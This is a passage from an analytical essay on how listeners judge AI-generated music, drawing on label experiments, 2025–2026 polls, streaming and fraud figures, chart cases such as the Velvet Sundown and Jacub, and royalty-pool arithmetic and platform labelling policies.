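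2. Before asking any questions, the researchers remind some people in each group that a present can affect how music sounds to them. The others get a reminder about something irrelevant.
3. Everyone rates the song and says, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a human made it.

If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human author, the gift should raise both the ratings and the number of "human" guesses. The reminder should then bring that number back down, because it gives people another explanation for their pleasure. Psychologists have similarly found that people in a good mood rate their life satisfaction more highly unless someone points out what caused the mood. If belief affects enjoyment but not the reverse, the gift might still raise the ratings, but it should hardly change the guesses.

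The present could confound the result by making people more trusting in general, and so more likely to say "human" about any song. Changing enjoyment in another way, such as letting some people get to know the song over a week, would help to check this, though familiarity might itself make a song seem more human. The researchers could also add groups who hear the song with a "human" or "AI" label, to compare the effect of belief on enjoyment with the effect of enjoyment on belief for the same recording. Both effects may well be real, so that a listener who thinks a person wrote a song may enjoy it a little more, and then feel surer of its human origin.

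### A missing person or a dislike of AI

Lower ratings under an AI label support the expression view only if listeners give them because they miss having a human author. The ratings could equally come from resentment of AI companies or a general distrust of machines. The drop in perceived intention is among the better evidence that listeners miss a human author, because it was larger than the drop in enjoyment. The brain scans also support this explanation, since Steinbeis and Koelsch published them in 2009, long before anyone had reason to resent Suno for its training data or for taking musicians' work.

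The listeners who described nonexistent differences in rhythm and dissonance when a piano seemed to play itself are a clearer case of prejudice, because caring about the performer can't explain hearing differences that aren't there. General drops in ratings of liking or quality could reflect either prejudice or caring about the performer. Either could also explain why people who consider creativity uniquely human mark AI music down most, since they may be protecting their pride or applying a considered view of art.

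Researchers could separate the wish for a human author from dislike of AI by including music with no author and no AI. They might play the same piece to several groups, telling one that AI made it and another that it came from throwing dice, as in the game attributed to Mozart. If ratings fell as much under the dice label as under the AI label, listeners would seem to be missing a composer. If ratings fell only under the AI label, they would be objecting to AI itself. Another group could hear a generated song and learn that a woman had written the words about her dead father, as Telisha Jones did. People who want someone to have meant the song should respond more warmly to it, while people who simply dislike AI should not.

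Even the evidence that favours the expression view is about belief in a human author, and a false belief seems to work as well as a true one. In Wu and Holmes' second experiment, a false "human" label helped AIVA's pieces at least as much as a true one helped the real composers' pieces. A streaming service that credited generated tracks to invented composers would probably give its listeners slightly more vivid stories. It would also deceive them and, as Wu and Holmes point out, deprive human musicians of credit and payment for the work the AI learned from.

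## What people say they want

Pollsters can ask people what they would accept from a singer they love and whether they want AI music in the charts, which researchers can't learn by playing them a short clip. Ipsos has run two such polls for Deezer, which published the results in November 2025 and November 2026. Each time, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan.

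### What changed in a year

| Opinion about fully AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It should carry a clear label | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music | 64% | 67% | +3 (significant, according to Deezer) |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| It doesn't belong in the main charts beside human music | 52% | 60% | +8 |
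| "I would listen at least once, out of curiosity" (streaming users) | 66% | 61% | −5 (significant, according to Deezer) |
| "I would skip it without listening" (streaming users) | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| "I would like to filter it out" (streaming users) | 45% | 41% | −4 |

The 2025 figures come from Wendel, Deezer's press officer, and most of the 2026 figures come from his announcement a year later. The 2026 figure for skipping comes from Schwarzkopp's *Deezer-Studie* (2026), a report in the German trade magazine MusikWoche.

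By a rough calculation, chance would rarely move a figure by more than about 1.5 points between simple random samples of 9,000 people, or 1.7 points between samples of the roughly 6,700 who use streaming services. Of the changes that have no note beside them, those in skipping, filtering and the charts are larger than that, and the change in worry about livelihoods is smaller. Ipsos instead surveyed people online and used quotas to match each country's population, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

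The eight-point rise is the largest change in the table and one of the hardest to interpret. In Germany, 33 per cent wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out of the charts altogether and another 27 per cent wanted separate AI charts, according to Schwarzkopp. Together they make 60 per cent, so the eight-country figure, also 60 per cent, probably combines both answers. If Deezer's 2025 figure included only people who wanted the songs kept out altogether, some of the rise comes from the change in counting.

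Over the same year, the share of people who use AI at least weekly rose 13 points to 49 per cent, while the share who say they trust it fell from 19 to 17 per cent. There is no sign here of people warming to AI music as they get used to the technology, which some of AI's defenders expect them to do.

### Americans cooled, Brazilians didn't

Opinion changed most in the United States. The share of Americans in the survey who called AI a valuable tool for musicians fell from 54 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent a year later. The share who feared a loss of creativity rose four points to 69 per cent, and the share who expected AI to play a significant part in making music fell 11 points to 51 per cent. Wendel counts this last change as a more negative attitude, but it is a forecast, and someone who expects AI to play a smaller part could be glad about it.

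Much of the change in American opinion may have little to do with music. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, even as more of them use it. Seven in ten expect it to cut jobs. People who have started to worry about their own jobs may well answer a question about musicians differently.

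Even after falling 17 points, the American figure is slightly above the eight-country average of 35 per cent. Brazil pulls that average up, since 61 per cent of Brazilians call AI a valuable tool. If each country counts about equally, the other six must average around 30 per cent. So Americans now mostly share the view that Europeans, Canadians and Japanese people already held.

Brazilians are also the most likely to believe they have heard fully AI-generated music (63 per cent, up from 46). Hearing it does not necessarily make people like it. In Germany, the share who think they have heard such music rose from 36 to 50 per cent, while the share who expect it to become popular fell from 46 to 33 per cent. In Japan, 46 per cent say they have never heard any, compared with 32 per cent across all eight countries.

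The French worry most about creativity (76 per cent) and are keenest on labels. Slightly more of them want labels on AI-assisted music (90 per cent) than on fully AI-generated music (88 per cent). The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that many people who ask for labels simply want to know whether AI was involved, and have no particular threshold of AI use in mind.

### Mixing, singing and writing the whole song

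People do set limits on how artists may use AI. Across the eight countries, 45 per cent find it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track. But 54 per cent find it unacceptable for that artist to release a full track with little human involvement.

In the German results, 57 per cent object to a favourite act using a voice that isn't their own, about the same as the 54 per cent who object to a whole song with little human involvement. People seem to regard the voice as the part of a record that most belongs to the artist, and so to think that replacing it is about as bad as replacing everything.

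*In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star*, by the management consultancy Bain, describes a similar distinction among consumers in the United States. In its 2025 survey, about 62 per cent said they would be less likely to engage with music generated wholly or partly by AI, or wouldn't engage with it at all. Yet most were open to artists using AI to help develop a song or to improve the sound of instruments and vocals. Taken literally, these answers conflict, because a song that an artist developed with AI may well be "partly" AI-generated. Presumably people take "generated by AI" to mean music made by a machine rather than by a musician using AI.

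This supports a modest form of the expression view, in which a song needs a person behind it but that person may use any tools they like. It also makes labels harder to design. About four in five people want AI-assisted music labelled too. If Suno's Mikey Shulman is right that nearly all music will soon contain some AI, a plain "AI" label would appear on nearly everything and wouldn't help listeners identify the difference they care about. When Ipsos asked Germans what a label should include, the most popular answer was how the artist had used AI (48 per cent).

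### Polls that Deezer did not pay for

In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,119 American adults whether AI-generated music is generally better or worse than music by professionals. Half said worse, 3 per cent said better, 9 per cent said about equal and 37 per cent weren't sure.

| Compared with professionals, AI is at making music that is... | Better | About equal | Worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
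| Meaningful | 7% | 9% | 50% | 34% |
| Emotional | 7% | 10% | 48% | 34% |
| Innovative | 14% | 14% | 39% | 34% |
| Popular | 7% | 18% | 39% | 36% |
| Relaxing | 10% | 19% | 34% | 37% |
| Fun | 11% | 20% | 34% | 35% |

Americans doubt AI most on meaning and emotion, and least on fun and relaxation. Both philosophical camps would predict roughly this, since music can relax people without having an author but arguably needs one to be meaningful. Similarly, in the label experiments, an "AI" label reduced listeners' enjoyment less than it reduced their sense that the music was meant to express something.

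But most of these people had never knowingly heard AI music. Only 20 per cent told YouGov that they had ever listened to it, while 62 per cent gave an opinion on its quality, so at least 42 per cent of the sample gave an opinion without knowingly having heard any. Their answers are good evidence of what people expect from AI music, but not of how it sounds to them. People are also divided on whether the gap will last, with 38 per cent expecting AI to be at least as good as professionals in ten years and 36 per cent expecting it to still be worse.

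In a September 2025 survey of Americans by the entertainment data company Luminate, 44 per cent were less interested in music if its makers had used generative AI, and 24 per cent were more interested (*Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music*, 2026). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that this 20-point gap had been 13 points in May, and that about a third of people were indifferent.

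Luminate got almost the same result for film and television (43 per cent were less interested, 24 per cent more), so a good part of what these polls measure is probably people's attitude to AI in general. If people objected to AI music mainly because a song is one person speaking to another, we would expect them to object to it more than to AI in a television series made by hundreds of people.

Bain's 62 per cent and Luminate's 44 per cent come from the same country and year, but Bain's figure includes people who are "less likely" to engage as well as those who refuse, and Luminate also let people say they were more interested. The samples differed too. An 18-point gap between two reputable surveys is a good reason not to quote either figure as the share of Americans who reject AI music. Still, none of these polls found more people in favour than against.

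### Why the young seem harsher

Young people were the most critical of AI music in YouGov's poll. Among under-30s, 64 per cent called it worse than professionals' music, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 65 and over.

Most of that difference comes from people who had no opinion. Among the over-65s, 57 per cent weren't sure, compared with 22 per cent of the under-30s. Among those with an opinion, about 86 per cent of the over-65s and 81 per cent of the under-30s said "worse". The figure for the over-65s is based on only about 90 people, but it doesn't support the idea that older Americans are more favourable to AI. Young people held stronger views. They were far more likely to say "much worse" (44 per cent against 17), and also more likely to say that AI is *better* than professionals at making meaningful music (11 per cent against 2).

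Luminate found that older people were the least interested in AI music. This is compatible with YouGov's result, because older people may not know whether AI music is any good and still not want to hear it. But opinion changed fastest among the young. Between May and September 2025, the share of Gen Z and Gen Alpha who were less interested rose by six points, and their discomfort with AI in songs caught up with that of their grandparents' generation. The research company Conjointly (2026) found something similar in Australia, where 52 per cent of under-30s said they would enjoy a favourite song less if they learned that AI had helped make it, compared with 44 per cent of people between 30 and 55.

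Young people also report listening to more of it. MusicRadar's *The kids are alright* describes a Morgan Stanley survey in which 55 per cent of people aged 30 to 44 said they listened to AI music, for about two and a half hours a week. The figure was higher still in the youngest group, and 25 per cent among people aged 44 to 64. These results are very hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that only 4 per cent of American adults listen regularly. Morgan Stanley's respondents heard most of their AI music on YouTube and TikTok, so perhaps they counted joke songs and video soundtracks, which other people might not consider listening to music. The Deezer surveys are also incomplete, because Ipsos set an upper age limit of 65 in 2025, which excluded nearly everyone in the age group that was most often unsure in YouGov's poll.

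### What it means to agree with a statement

Deezer has a stake in these results. It sells software that detects AI-generated tracks, and Billboard uses it to check chart songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. The company called for action on AI music in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026). Five weeks before it published the second survey, it announced a switch that will let users exclude AI-generated tracks completely (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). When the first survey came out, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said it was "reassuring to see that we have broad support for our efforts".

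There is no reason to think that Ipsos or Deezer altered the numbers. Deezer even reported that the share of streaming users who want to filter out AI music fell from 45 to 41 per cent, which is bad for its new switch. A sponsor is more likely to influence which questions are asked and which answers reach the headline. The headline of the 2026 announcement is about the 80 per cent who want labels, and the filtering figure comes much further down.

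The form of the questions also affects the results. Many of the results are shares of people who agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Some statements are also easy to agree with, since people can accept that AI *could* lead to a loss of creativity even if they think it unlikely. Similarly, people can say they want labels without giving anything up. A tougher question would be whether they would pay a euro more a month for a service that labels its music reliably.

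The 2025 Ipsos survey also opened with the listening test that 97 per cent of people failed. If people learned their results before the questions on labels, some may have been more inclined than usual to say they wanted labels.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements should raise every figure by a similar amount, so it can't explain why the same survey found 80 per cent agreement on labels but only 35 per cent agreement that AI is a valuable tool for musicians. Differences between statements, and changes from one year to the next, are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

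People can also worry about musicians without disliking AI music. In 2025, 73 per cent thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material to generate music without the artist's clear approval, and 69 per cent thought fully AI-generated tracks should earn lower payouts than human ones. Neither opinion is about how the tracks sound. In 2026, 69 per cent saw a threat to musicians' livelihoods, but only 43 per cent of streaming users said they would skip the music. If streaming users worry about as much as everyone else, at least 26 per cent of them think AI music threatens musicians but don't say they would skip it. Similarly, in 1930 Americans posted coupons in support of cinema musicians but kept going to the talkies.

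### Curious, and still reaching for the skip button

Some of Deezer's figures look contradictory. In 2026, 61 per cent of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 43 per cent said they would skip it without listening if they came across it. These add up to 104 per cent, so at least 4 per cent must have said both. The minimum overlap in 2025 was 6 per cent, and the actual overlap in both years could be far larger.

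Someone can sensibly give both answers. Suppose a woman reads about Xania Monet and looks up a song out of curiosity. A week later, an obscure AI-generated track comes on in a playlist of soul singers. She skips it because her curiosity is satisfied and she wanted to hear human singers. She needs a label for both decisions, first to find AI-generated music and then to avoid it.

Wanting a label is also different from wanting a ban or a filter. Among streaming users, 72 per cent want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, and 41 per cent want to filter it out. So at least 31 per cent want to know but don't ask for a filter. They may want to decide song by song, or they may simply dislike being fooled.

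### Predicting one's own enjoyment

Several of these questions ask people to predict how they would react, and their predictions may be wrong. According to the University of Dayton, Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88 per cent of consumers prefer human-made music in the abstract. But an AI label made no difference to participants' ratings of a song they had just heard.

Poe explains their continued reluctance to endorse AI songs by saying that people like the music but "don't want to be seen liking it". Some may be embarrassed. Others may be acting on principle, like someone who likes a shirt but won't recommend the shop because of how it treats its workers. Embarrassment should fade if AI music becomes ordinary, but the principled objection might last until musicians get paid.

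Conjointly asked 1,351 people in Australia about a song they already liked, which is closer to the case that matters most to artists. Forty-six per cent expected to enjoy the song less if they learned that AI had helped make it, and 10 per cent expected to enjoy it more. The label experiments mostly found small average drops, but they don't refute this result. A small average drop could occur if nearly half of listeners each enjoyed a song slightly less, and the experiments used music that listeners didn't already know.

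## What people play, and who gets paid

Streaming services can count how often people play AI music, so they don't need to ask whether people would skip it. They also count how much AI music they receive, and the two figures are very different.

### Half the uploads, under one per cent of the listening

In April 2025 Deezer estimated that it received about 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 18 per cent of new uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported 90,000 a day in June 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. Growth may have paused since then. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026) still reported nearly 90,000 a day in November.

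Apple Music also receives many AI-generated tracks. Its vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI", and that they got less than 0.5 per cent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. In an open letter to the industry in May, reported by 9to5Mac, Apple put the share more loosely at "significantly less than 1%". Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, gave the 0.5 per cent figure again in August, but this seems to be the same estimate. Apple also told its partners that nobody had ever played 65 per cent of the AI songs on its service, according to AppleMagazine's summary of a Billboard report.

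Deezer's listening figure, between 1 and 3 per cent of streams, looks several times higher than Apple's. But Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. Deezer (2025) had earlier estimated the fraudulent share at up to 70 per cent.

To commit the fraud, someone generates a large number of songs, uploads them under invented names, uses bots to play them, and collects the royalties. Spreading the plays thinly across many songs helps avoid attention. A human musician could do the same with human-made songs, but would need far longer to make enough of them.

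If bots account for 85 per cent of the AI streams on Deezer, listening by people makes up the remainder, between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams, which agrees with Apple's figure. At a fraud rate of 70 per cent, it would be between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. These estimates are rough because they combine a fraud rate from 2025 with a listening share that Deezer was still reporting in 2026, but people's listening to fully AI-generated music is probably well below 1 per cent of streams on the two services.

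By the same figures, most fake streams on Deezer are of tracks that aren't AI-generated. If AI tracks get 1 to 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fake, they account for between about a tenth and a third of all fake streams.

### Why low listening is weak evidence of dislike

Most Deezer users have had little chance to hear AI music there, so Deezer's low figure doesn't show that they have heard it and rejected it. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its editorial playlists and automatic recommendations, and says this is why so few people play them. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks this way, according to Wendel. Deezer's explanation makes its policy look effective, but it is plausible, since people can't choose a song they never see. It's unclear whether Apple recommends AI tracks in the same way as other tracks. If it does, its low figure is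 better evidence about taste than Deezer's.

Most human music isn't played much either. At the end of 2025, the world's audio streaming services held 253 million tracks, according to Luminate data in Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. Almost half got fewer than ten streams during the year, and 88 per cent got fewer than 1,000. The count includes old and new tracks, both human and AI-generated, so it doesn't show how new human songs do. But it does show that most tracks get few plays, so a lack of plays doesn't necessarily mean that listeners disliked a track.

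Comparing a share of new uploads with a share of all listening is also unfair, because most listening is to older songs. In Québec, songs released in the previous 18 months get 28 per cent of streams, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Growth of music streaming slows*. If AI tracks were a third of everything released in that time, and people played them as often as the average new song, they would get about 9 per cent of streams.

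Genuine AI listening is still around a twentieth of that, so the average AI track does much worse than the average new human one. But the human average includes new albums by the most famous singers, promoted through advertising and radio, so a teenager's first single would also fall far below it.

A streaming service could settle much of this with an experiment. It could recommend equally unknown AI and human tracks to randomly chosen users, without labels, and compare how often people skip or save each kind. Then it could add labels for half the users. Deezer has the detection software to do this, though its users might reasonably object to taking part without being told.

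### The AI tracks already in people's playlists

Nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 brought AI tracks with them in playlists they had built on other services, often while those services were still recommending such tracks. This is some of the best evidence that people will play AI music when nothing keeps it from them.

Terroy points out that the 57 per cent figure covers only new subscribers who came to Deezer from other services, while the 74 per cent figure is the share of streaming users who told Ipsos that they had no AI tracks in their playlists. Wendel announced the two together as if they applied to the same population. People who bother to move their playlists may have unusually large ones, which gives them more chances to have picked up an AI track. Some may have come to Deezer because they were fed up with AI music elsewhere. Nobody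 asked the new subscribers what they thought was in their playlists.

"At least one" is also a very low threshold. If a fraction *q* of the songs people save are AI-generated, and someone has saved *n* songs, the chance of having at least one AI track is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a library of 500 songs, that chance is 57 per cent if *q* is 0.17 per cent, or about one song in 600. The true share could be higher if AI tracks are concentrated in a few people's libraries. Still, the finding is compatible with the tiny listening shares on Deezer and Apple Music, and need not mean mass adoption.

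Detector errors probably explain little of the 57 per cent. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks as AI. At that rate, about 5 per cent of 500-song libraries would contain a wrongly flagged track. Errors alone could produce the 57 per cent only if people had saved more than 8,000 songs each.

People may also save a track without loving it, for example when they copy a friend's playlist or add a song for a party and forget it. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people who like AI songs replay them as they would any other song, but that "there is much less attachment to AI artists." He gave no figures. Deezer could check this by taking AI and human acts with similar audiences and comparing how often people who replay a song go on to follow the artist or play a second album.

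### The Velvet Sundown's million listeners

The Velvet Sundown gained listeners on Spotify before services began to keep AI acts out of recommendations. In June 2025 Reddit users noticed the unfamiliar band's songs in their Discover Weekly playlists, which Spotify fills with music it expects each user to like. They could find very little about the band online, according to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*. At the time, Spotify wasn't taking steps to label AI-generated content, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A man using the name Andrew Frelon then posed as the band's spokesman and fooled Rolling Stone, among others. On 3 July the people actually behind the music admitted that it was a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction".

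The news coverage brought the band a larger audience, so the revelation did not drive people away, at least at first. According to Radio X, the band went from about 300,000 monthly Spotify listeners to 1.3 million, having had no streams six weeks earlier.

But monthly listeners are a poor measure of whether people like a band. Spotify counts everyone who has played an artist at least once in the past 28 days, so someone who read about the hoax and listened to half a song counts as much as someone who played the album every night. Most of the later listeners probably came out of curiosity. The first 300,000 are more interesting because most of them had no reason to be curious about AI. They heard the songs among human ones, and few seem to have complained, though many may have let one song play while doing something else.

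### What the chart positions measured

Several AI acts have since reached the charts, and each chart counted something different.

| Act | Chart | What the chart counts |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking Rust | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads |
| Xania Monet | No. 30, a Billboard radio chart | Plays by radio stations |
| Jacub | No. 1, Spotify in Sweden | Streams |

Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" got the most attention in November 2025, but its chart position is the weakest evidence of what people play. Few people still buy downloads, so the song reached number one on the download chart with only about 2,500 sales according to Neon Music, or about 3,000 according to Taste of Country. Downloads cost a little over a dollar each, so one person could have bought that many for a few thousand dollars. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the chart can't rule it out. The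 song did not appear on the streaming charts, which would have required far more listeners. In Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025), the music industry scholar Josh Antonuccio noted that a third of the songs on that week's download chart were AI-generated.

The song stayed at number one for a second week, by which time many news outlets had reported that it was AI-generated, according to Particle.news' *AI-Made ‘Walk My Walk’ Holds No. 1 on Billboard’s Country Digital Sales*. As with the Velvet Sundown, the publicity may have attracted more buyers than it put off. With sales this low, a few hundred curious buyers could be enough to keep a song at number one.

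Xania Monet, the singer created by the poet Telisha Jones, was the first known AI artist to get enough airplay to reach a Billboard radio chart, according to Tubefilter's *AI performers are making it onto the Billboard charts* (2025). Airplay shows that the people who choose music for stations thought listeners would stay tuned. It is weaker evidence of what listeners wanted, since they didn't pick the song.

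The strongest case is Jacub, whose Swedish folk-pop song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I Know, You're Not Mine") topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden. A song reaches that position only if a large number of people play it, many of them repeatedly. Milmo (2026) reported in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* that the organisers of Sweden's official chart ruled the song ineligible after it emerged that it was partly AI-generated and that Jacub himself was an AI creation. The organisers made that decision, so it doesn't show whether Swedish listeners lost interest.

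Jacub's success is evidence against the idea that people will only ever tolerate AI music as background. It is weaker evidence about fully AI-generated music, because it rests on one song that human musicians seem to have helped make. But the song was played across a whole country, so most people who heard it cannot have found it obviously worthless.

### What an AI stream costs a singer

AI music can lower a singer's streaming royalties even if her own fans never play it, because streaming services pay artists from a shared pot of money. In a pro-rata royalty pool, a streaming service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it among tracks by their share of all streams:

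payment = pool × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a service has a pool of €10 million for the month and its users play songs 2 billion times, all by humans. Each stream is worth half a cent, so a singer with 200,000 streams brings in €1,000 before her label takes its share. Now suppose AI tracks take some of the streams that the service pays for.

The singer earns the same whether people play AI songs instead of human ones or in addition to them, provided the effect is spread evenly. She loses some of her streams if they play AI songs instead, while if they play them in addition, she keeps her streams but each is worth less, because subscribers still pay the same monthly fee. At an AI share of 20 per cent, she gets €800 either way.

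The effect may not be evenly spread, however. Suppose background music (for sleeping, studying and cafés) makes up a quarter of all streams, and AI tracks replace only this kind of music. The singer would then lose nothing, while a composer of background music who also started on €1,000 would lose much more than if the loss were evenly spread.

| AI share of paid streams | Left in the pool for humans | Singer, if everyone loses equally | Background composer, if AI replaces only background music |
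|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €10 million | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 0.5% | €9.95 million | €995 | €980 |
| 5% | €9.5 million | €950 | €800 |
| 20% | €8 million | €800 | €200 |

At AI music's current share of streams, the singer loses little, but only because Deezer removes fraudulent streams from its payment pool. If AI tracks had 3 per cent of streams and Deezer paid for all of them, she would lose €30. Removing 85 per cent of those streams reduces her loss to less than €5. For now, removing bot streams protects her income more than changing listeners' tastes would.

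Real services use more complicated formulas, and Deezer has its own payment model, but the basic problem remains as long as streams share a fixed pot. The example also covers only streaming income. A singer who lives mainly from concerts would hardly notice a 5 per cent cut in her streaming royalties, but it could matter a good deal to a songwriter who never performs.

### Could creators lose a quarter of their income by 2028?

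CISAC, a worldwide federation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, composers and other creators, published a much gloomier forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimates that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues are at risk by 2028, a loss that could reach €4 billion. Deezer took part in the study and quotes the forecast in its announcements. When Deezer announced that AI tracks had passed half of uploads, however, it also called the effect on human artists' royalties on its own service "minimal".

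Both statements could be true, because one is about 2028 and the other about now. But for streaming musicians to lose 25 per cent of their royalties through dilution of the royalty pool, AI tracks would need 25 per cent of paid streams. Their share is now about 0.5 per cent, so it would have to grow fiftyfold in roughly two years, doubling every four to five months.

Daily AI uploads rose from 20,000 to 90,000 in about fourteen months, doubling roughly every six and a half months, but they have shown little sign of growth since June. Listening has grown less. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that plays had seen no sustained rise to match the one in uploads. On present trends, dilution of streaming royalties will not cost musicians close to a quarter of their income by 2028.

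That doesn't refute the forecast, because income can be "at risk" without all of it being lost. Creators also earn money in ways that streaming figures don't cover. When a company generates the music for its advert instead of hiring a composer, a composer loses a fee and no streams are added on Deezer. Deezer's and Apple's figures also leave out people who listen to their own songs inside Suno, or to AI music on YouTube and TikTok, some of whom may be spending less time with human music as a result.

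A forecast of heavy losses is more believable for composers whose clients want something cheap and suitable than for singers with an audience. A large loss to one group could be almost invisible in figures for music as a whole, as it was with the cinema musicians of 1930. CISAC's member societies earn their income by collecting creators' royalties, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but they are also well placed to see these smaller payments disappear. Figures on commissions and licence fees for background music would test the forecast better than another year of streaming shares.

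### Will machine music make human music more valuable?

Others argue that if anyone can have endless music for free, music by a particular person will become scarce by comparison and people will pay more for it. Barmack gives one reason to believe this, writing that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. A machine can't give those fans another concert by a singer they have followed since school.

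Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar tested part of this idea with pictures in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023). In six experiments with almost 3,000 people, they varied whether pictures were labelled as made by humans or by AI. People valued pictures less under an AI label, even when they couldn't tell them from human ones. More importantly for this argument, people saw human-labelled pictures as more creative when they compared them with AI-labelled ones.

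The second result matters more because a bias against AI doesn't necessarily help human artists. If people rate AI pictures lower but human pictures the same as before, artists gain only a weak competitor. The argument depends on people rating human work higher when AI work is around, and Horton and colleagues found that this can happen.

This effect doesn't show that musicians will earn more. It depends on labels, so it wouldn't help a human song in a playlist where listeners don't know which songs are AI-generated. It also depends on the comparison being fresh in people's minds, and a contrast that works when two pictures sit side by side may fade once AI pictures are common and unremarkable. People can also judge someone more creative without being willing to pay for a concert ticket.

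Spending by fans offers only weak support so far. In Québec, sales of vinyl records rose by 311 per cent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec. Vinyl buyers are paying for something they don't need, since they could stream the same album. But vinyl sales have been rising since 2008, long before anyone could have been reacting to Suno. People still bought only about 400,000 records in 2025, while annual CD sales have fallen by more than 12 million since 2004. Local musicians haven't obviously benefited, as Québec artists' share of album sales fell from 24 to 18 per cent in one year.

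Concert sales are hard to interpret for the same reason. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour passed a billion dollars in ticket sales in 2023, when most people had never heard an AI-generated song. Many fans were already willing to pay a lot to see a musician live, so a good year for concerts in 2026 or 2027 would not show that AI had made them more willing. Comparing genres would give better evidence. If AI music has spread further in country than in jazz, say, and it makes people value human musicians more, spending on country concerts and records should have risen faster than the earlier trend would suggest.

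Even if the prediction is right, it will help some musicians far more than others. If AI tracks did cost the singer in the example €200 a month, she could make that up by selling eight more tickets a month at €25, before costs. The background composer who lost €800 has no audience to sell tickets to, because listeners don't know his name.

### Badges, filters and bans

Both predictions depend partly on rules that the services are still changing. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations limits how much they can dilute the royalty pool. Labeling them, which about four in five people say they want, lets listeners choose human work.

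Deezer has gone further than most large services. It began labelling fully AI-generated music in June 2025, and since July 2026 its policy has been to delete AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has streamed for six months. In December 2026 it is due to add a switch that filters out fully AI-generated music but not AI-assisted tracks, which Lanternier says are harder to detect. The number of people who use the switch will be a much better guide to what listeners want than the Ipsos survey, in which 41 per cent said they would like to filter the music out. However, many people never change a setting even when they care about it.

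Lanternier still thinks Deezer should pay for AI streams that real people choose. "We consider that it brings value to the user," he told Reuters. His position is close to the view that only the sound matters, and it is notable because he sells AI detection.

Under a rule announced in August 2026, Spotify puts an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity is AI-generated and leaves them out of its recommendations by default, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*. Artists can apply the badge themselves, or Spotify can add a "Likely AI Persona" badge to a profile with a photorealistic invented face. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) adds that artists can appeal, and that the badge does not depend on how they made the music. Spotify has a separate system of credits in which artists can say how they used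 AI.

Under Spotify's rule, a man who uploads a hundred fully AI-generated songs under his own name and photograph can avoid the badge, while a guitarist who plays every note but invents a face for her profile may get one and lose her place in recommendations. The rule would work well against another Velvet Sundown, but it won't stop AI tracks from diluting the royalty pool if real people put their names to them. It will also make low listening figures harder to interpret, and Spotify has more than 30 per cent of the streaming market, according to Barmack.

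Apple relies more on disclosure. In August 2026 it announced a "Made With AI" label for songs in which generative AI created a material part, and it requires the companies that deliver the music to declare which songs qualify. They may be tempted not to declare them, though Apple has also built its own detection software. Billboard does not ban AI music either, but Luminate, which supplies its data, has started to identify AI releases, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?*.

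Two smaller services have stricter policies. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that Bandcamp has banned AI-generated tracks and Tidal has stopped paying royalties for them. A ban gives fans the clearest signal that they are paying a human, but its reliability depends on how well the service can detect AI music. It also excludes people like Telisha Jones, who wrote all her own lyrics.

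Refusing to pay for AI streams removes the main reason for fraud, but it would not rescue every musician. In the example where AI tracks replace only background music and reach 20 per cent of streams, suppose the service paid nothing for those tracks and divided the whole €10 million among human musicians. The background composer would get €250 instead of €200. Musicians outside background music, who had lost no listeners to AI, would gain more, going from €1,000 to €1,250.
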